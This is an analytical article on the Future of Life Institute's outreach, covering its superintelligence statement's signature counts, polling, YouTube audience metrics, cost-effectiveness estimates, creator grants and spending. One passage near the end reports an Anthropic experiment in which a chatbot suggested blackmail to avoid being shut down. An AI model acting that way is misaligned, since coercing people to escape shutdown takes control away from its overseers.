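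The latest signature counts differ between two websites. In July 2026 the campaign site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In August the Future of Life Institute's main website showed 134,015. The two figures probably cover different things, because signatures had grown by only about 6,400 in the nine months to July and it would be odd for them to nearly double in the next month. The lower number is safer to use because it comes with some explanation of what it includes.

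FLI checks published signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review them. In *Statement on Superintelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum, plex (2025) thought that Ekō's version involved less checking but more privacy. FLI lists 31,810 signatures for the pause letter on one page of its website and 33,707 on another.

In a US poll that FLI released with the statement, 64% of respondents thought that superintelligence should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the current path of fast, unregulated development. From this, Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent. Some of them were probably undecided: on regulation, 73% were in favour and 12% against, which leaves 15% in neither group. The 64%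 figure is a more accurate measure of opposition, and it is still a large majority.

### A prohibition without instructions

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work and that one would be difficult to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. FLI's stated purpose, which is close to Alexander's defence, was to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

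In the press release, Russell said the proposal was not a ban, or even a moratorium, "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the statement's word "prohibition". The statement also requires public buy-in, which is not a safety measure, so even a perfectly safe system would have to wait for it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave a plainer reason for signing. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying is very low, though it need not be zero.

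Ball is right that someone has to decide when scientists have reached a consensus, and how to recognise a project heading for superintelligence before it gets there. But FLI got a very broad coalition by leaving the hardest questions for later. Bannon and Rice, for example, would be unlikely to agree on which agency should enforce the rule.

### The videos around the statement

The Future of Life Institute added several videos to its website in the months before the statement. Its later archive list has nine entries from 27 July to 27 October 2025, including *AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future* on 27 July, *Superintelligent AI – Our Best or Worst Idea?* on 3 October, and both *7 Laws To Stop AI From Killing Us All* and *ChatGPT in a robot does exactly what experts warned* on 9 October. *AI's first kill and why top experts predict our extinction* has a page dated 23 July but is missing from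 the list.

It is not clear that FLI made any of these five videos. Its site gives each one a title and a date but doesn't say who made it, who paid for it or which channel first carried it. FLI lists most of them under the heading "Recent videos from FLI", next to a link to its own YouTube channel, which is some evidence that it made them. But it also pays outside creators through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, which had funded 30 projects by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Those creators have to disclose the money in a way that suits their own platform, so FLI's uncredited pages would look the same whether it had made a video, paid for it or just liked it.

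"Tech & AI Forum at UNGA80 Anthony Aguirre", dated 3 October, and "Emilia Javorsky on the Risks and Opportunities of AI", dated 27 October, are easier to place because both feature senior FLI staff, though someone outside FLI may have filmed even these.

The Javorsky video is the only one of these seven dated after the statement's launch, and none of the seven titles mentions the statement. The earlier ones may have been meant to prepare an audience for it, or FLI may just have been posting more videos that autumn. The dates may also be unreliable, since FLI's website dates the statement 22 September 2025, a month too early, and the launch press release March 2026, five months too late.

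The video that plainly asked people to sign the superintelligence statement came from Siliconversations, an independent YouTube channel that makes animations about AI safety. The channel has about 150,000 subscribers, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its creator covered the statement before the end of October and told viewers that this might be the most important video he had ever made. In its October newsletter, FLI promoted the video as the work of "our friends" and described it as a short explanation of why the matter was urgent and why readers should sign. FLI did not mention paying for the video.

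Another campaign group's results show why FLI might want help from an established creator. The Inquirer reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, an AI fairness and accountability nonprofit, told the newspaper that the money going into the opposing AI camps had polarised the field. She thinks this weakens policy when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, pointed the newspaper instead to the people on the left and right who had endorsed a later declaration on AI. Both could be right, since policymakers can still be divided over an alliance that includes Bannon and Bernie Sanders.

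No available evidence links any of these videos to signatures. The pause letter had more than 30,000 signatures before its anniversary video came out, so most of them cannot have come from that video. The superintelligence statement is harder to judge, because Siliconversations covered it during the same days as the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC and the Guardian, and many people could have signed after seeing any of them. A Manifold forecasting question, *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have*, had a YouTube video in its description and resolved at between 30,000 and 99,999, but this confirms only the rough size of the total. FLI's published figures are totals, and to measure a video's effect it would have to count the people who signed after following that video's link.

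## How many people watched, and how that changed

The growth of FLI's channel between 2022 and 2025 is hard to determine because YouTube shows visitors a channel's current totals but not its past ones. Earlier figures are available only if someone recorded them at the time. The most reliable dated figure is about 17 million views in September 2025.

| Date | Channel subscribers | Channel views | Other FLI audiences |
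|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no dated count | no dated count | no dated count |
| 2023 | no dated count | no dated count | over 10,000 podcast listeners, 40,000 newsletter readers |
| 2024 | no dated count | no dated count | no dated count |
| September 2025 | no dated count | about 17 million | no dated count |
| 2026 | no dated count | no dated count | over 70,000 newsletter readers |
| Undated | 99,100 | no count | no count |

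The Future of Life Institute's channel probably had just under 100,000 subscribers at some point. That count comes from an undated copy of the channel page on a mirror site, so it isn't a reliable basis for calculating a growth rate.

Statistics services don't help much either. socialdiscovery.app's *Future of Life Institute* page, from mid-2026, gives no totals. It puts the channel's pace at one video every ten days, averaging an hour each, but lists ten videos from 7 to 31 May alone. Either May was unusually busy or the service misses some videos.

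The newsletter's mailing list grew by about 75% in roughly three years. But people also join it because they signed an open letter or want a grant, so its growth is weak evidence about the size of the YouTube audience.

### Most of the views belong to three films

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Abramovitch, who gives out grants through the funding platform Manifund, and Manifund's Austin Chen tried to work out which AI safety channels gave donors the most for their money. They credited the FLI Podcast with 17 million views at a cost of $500,000.

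Michaël Trazzi, an interviewer and filmmaker whose own channels had done badly in the ranking, objected in a comment under the post that 17 million was the total for FLI's whole channel. His own count for the podcast playlist was closer to 1 million. The channel's three most-watched videos, about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, had about 12 million between them. Abramovitch confirmed that he had counted the whole channel. FLI had not yet answered his request for data, and he accepted that the estimate was very uncertain.

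By Trazzi's figures, three films account for about 71% of the channel's views, the podcast for about 6%, and everything else, including the campaign videos, for a little under a quarter. The podcast's share is the least certain, because "closer to 1M" could easily mean 700,000 or 1.5 million views, which would make it 4% or 9%. Either way, most of FLI's YouTube views came from a few dramatic films, although it publishes mostly interviews.

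FLI had released about 250 podcast episodes by then. If the playlist includes most of them, episodes averaged around 4,000 views. The films' total is a poor measure of growth after 2022, because both Slaughterbots films came out before that year and some of their views may be years old.

### Counting minutes instead of views

A view could come from somebody who left after a minute or somebody who stayed for two hours, so Abramovitch used viewer-minutes, which are views multiplied by the video's length and the average share of it that people watched. He used creators' own data where he could get it, and otherwise generally assumed that people watched 33%.

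Trazzi thought this was much too generous for podcasts. People watch about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but only 12% of his most popular podcast episodes. For a million views of hour-long episodes, the two assumptions give:

- 1,000,000 × 60 minutes × 0.33 = 19.8 million viewer-minutes, or 330,000 hours
- 1,000,000 × 60 minutes × 0.12 = 7.2 million viewer-minutes, or 120,000 hours

At a cost of $500,000, the podcast got either about 40 or about 14 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch estimated that paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about 8. By this measure, the podcast did either about five times as well as advertising or less than twice as well, depending on a number that FLI could look up. The cost is also doubtful. Trazzi guessed that the $500,000 represented five years at $100,000 a year, and he doubted that it could cover the films as well.

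The podcast still accounts for a larger share of minutes watched than of views. If the three big films average eight minutes and people watch 40% of each, the films would have about 38 million viewer-minutes. The podcast would then have between a sixth and a third of the combined viewer-minutes, compared with a thirteenth of the views. Including podcast apps would raise its share further. Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from audio than from YouTube, and the same may well be true of FLI.

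Abramovitch then adjusted the minutes for quality by multiplying them by three scores. The first reflects how influential the audience is, with an average person counting as 1. The second reflects how well a video conveys its message compared with the videos of Robert Miles, whom almost everyone he asked named first among AI safety YouTubers. The third runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how far the donor agrees with the message. An interview show with a small expert audience could score well on influence, but the scores are mostly personal judgement, and Abramovitch invited readers to use their own.

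*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) discusses a more basic objection from Michael Dickens, who suspected that the hundredth minute somebody watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch answered that longer works are more likely to make people act, and asked when anyone had last done something because of a one-minute video. Dickens's point seems the more serious of the two for an interview show, because its regular audience has already heard the main arguments many times.

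### Whether FLI bought views

A channel can also raise its view counts through paid promotion, which shows a video as an ad to people who did not look for it. Abramovitch put the price at about three cents for a view of around 15 seconds. At that rate, a million views would cost $30,000, which FLI could easily afford.

Trazzi wrote that a couple of the podcasts in the ranking had inflated their views with advertisements, and suggested checking the ratio of likes to views. People who see a video because of an advertisement rarely press the like button. His example was a podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes, a ratio of 0.25%, which he called 20 to 40 times too low for an unpromoted video. That implies a normal ratio of 5% to 10%, which seems high for hour-long interviews that many people play in the background.

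None of this shows that FLI bought views. Trazzi did not name the podcasts he suspected, and he gave no like counts for FLI's podcast. A low ratio of likes to views could also have other explanations, since people who watch a film inside a news article or in a classroom rarely press like either. FLI could settle the question by publishing YouTube's breakdown of where its viewers came from.

FLI buys advertising for some of its campaigns. Protect What's Human, for example, began with advertisements across the United States, according to FLI's *Communications* page. Promoting the podcast too would not be improper. Trazzi saw no problem with it, as long as nobody mistakes the extra views for real interest.

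### 75 million views and 10,000 listeners

The same page puts the combined views of the two Slaughterbots films at over 75 million. That figure must include views outside the channel, whose videos had 17 million views in total in September 2025. Trazzi gave 12 million views for the top three videos. Even if the two Slaughterbots films had all of those, at least 63 million views would have come from elsewhere, presumably from other YouTube channels, social media and news sites.

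FLI does not explain how it reached the total, and some social networks count a view after two or three seconds of an autoplaying video. The figure may be a fair measure of how widely the films spread, but adding it to the channel's views would count some views twice. FLI also doesn't update the page very carefully. It still lists "140+ episodes" of the podcast, though the feed had 269 by June 2026.

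The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2023* lists more than 10,000 "active listeners" for the podcast, but doesn't define "active" or specify whether YouTube viewers count. Somebody who watched 30 episodes on YouTube would add 30 views but count as at most one listener, so the listener and view figures are compatible, but neither can be used to verify the other.

### Prizes and grants for other people's videos

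From 2024, FLI put more effort into getting other people to make things about AI. Its Superintelligence Imagined contest ran from May to August that year and asked for work explaining the risks of superintelligence to the general public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024*, it received over 180 entries, including videos, games, graphic novels and short stories. Six winners shared $70,000.

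The filmmaker Suzy Shepherd won the $20,000 grand prize for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film set in the writers' room of a television show like *Black Mirror*. Trazzi reports that by September 2025 it had 500,000 views, about half as many as he had counted for FLI's entire podcast playlist. He believed Shepherd had made it for less than $20,000, perhaps less than $10,000. He also praised her for writing an original story while many other channels were retelling the same few scenarios to much the same audience.

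If people watched a third of the film on average, it had about 4.5 million viewer-minutes, or more than 220 per dollar of the grand prize. That overstates the contest's return, because FLI chose the best entry and paid for five others too. Dividing the film's viewer-minutes by all $70,000 in prizes gives about 64 per dollar, excluding staff time and the audience for the other winners. That is still better than the podcast on either assumption, although the podcast figure leaves out audio.

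In 2025, FLI followed this with a contest based on *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's essay on why and how to avoid building AGI and superintelligence, and what to build instead. The contest offered over $100,000 in prizes for digital media that would bring the essay's ideas to more people and motivate "action in the real world". The first contest had asked for work about superintelligence in general, so this one was closer to a campaign for FLI's own position.

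FLI had also worked directly with other video makers. It announced a video with its "partners at Pindex" in its newsletter *New $4 million grants program!*

FLI made this kind of support permanent in 2025 by launching the Digital Media Accelerator. It plans to spend $100,000 a month on the program, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That would be $1.2 million a year, more than half of what FLI spent on education and outreach in 2024. FLI looks for creators who already have a following, especially those who will keep covering AI safety in their regular output. It suggests explainers on YouTube, a daily AI news account on TikTok, or a short series about jobs on an established education channel. In September 2026, its priority topics were AI companies' race to replace people, harms from advanced systems, and the possibility of losing control of those systems.

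This approach makes sense for an organisation whose own interviews get a few thousand views each, because a creator with a million subscribers can reach people who would never search for FLI. Many of the views from these grants appear on other people's channels, so the totals for FLI's channel miss a growing part of its audience.

### Channels that grew faster

Two younger channels show how large an audience AI risk can get on YouTube. One is AI in Context, run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Its first video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, has passed 10 million views, and its second has passed 3 million. Together, the two videos have about three quarters as many views as FLI's whole channel had in September 2025. The first video cost about $126,000, including $75,200 of staff time, according to figures its host, Aric Floyd, gave Abramovitch.

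The other is Species, which Drew Spartz built for about $200,000, including a year of his own time. By April 2026 it had more than 300,000 subscribers, about three times as many as FLI, though the FLI figure is undated.

Spartz told an audience in Berkeley about a video that did poorly until he changed its title. It was about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video then reached 10 million views.

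FLI's move from guests' names to bold claims in its podcast titles looks like a milder version of the same idea. Stronger titles risk overstating the evidence, and FLI had already exaggerated the death toll when it promoted its nuclear war simulation.

A video's subject also matters. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships. Two of FLI's videos from May 2026 fit that finding, *Why the job market is collapsing* and an interview about chatbots as rivals to the family.

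The comparison is somewhat unfair to FLI because AI in Context makes polished documentaries for people who have never thought about the subject, while FLI mostly posts long interviews that people can also hear in a podcast app. FLI's own films are a fairer comparison, and they reached millions.

Larger audiences also don't always take more action. In May 2025 the channel Siliconversations, which later promoted FLI's superintelligence statement, released a video about emailing politicians with a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. Trazzi believed, from talking to people involved, that a ControlAI video with the channel Rational Animations led to many fewer emails from 1.4 million views. He attributed the difference to Siliconversations making the request the whole point of its video. FLI's campaign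 videos were also meant to prompt action, so the number of people who acted would be a better measure of them than views or minutes watched.

### What FLI spent on outreach

FLI's annual reports give the following figures, but FLI changed its accounting categories after 2022.

| Year | Education and outreach | Policy research, outreach and advocacy | All spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $660,000 ("media and outreach", without staff) | no matching category | $4.4 million |
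| 2023 | $3,199,855 | $2,161,384 | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $2,081,512 | $5,316,827 | $17.4 million |

The apparent fivefold rise in outreach spending from 2022 to 2023 is misleading. The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2022* lists staff separately, at 62% of all spending. Later reports divide spending by programme, with no separate line for staff, so the 2023 figure probably includes outreach staff's salaries.

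FLI's spending categories for 2023 and 2024 have the same names but are hard to compare. Spending on education and outreach fell by 35%, while spending in the policy category, which also includes outreach, more than doubled. FLI may have moved money from public education to lobbying, or it may have counted some of the same work under a different category. Total spending in the two categories rose by 38%, from $5.4 million to $7.4 million.

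FLI does not list its YouTube spending separately in any of these years. The education and outreach total may also cover press work, the newsletter, the website and events, so dividing it by the channel's views would not give the cost per view.
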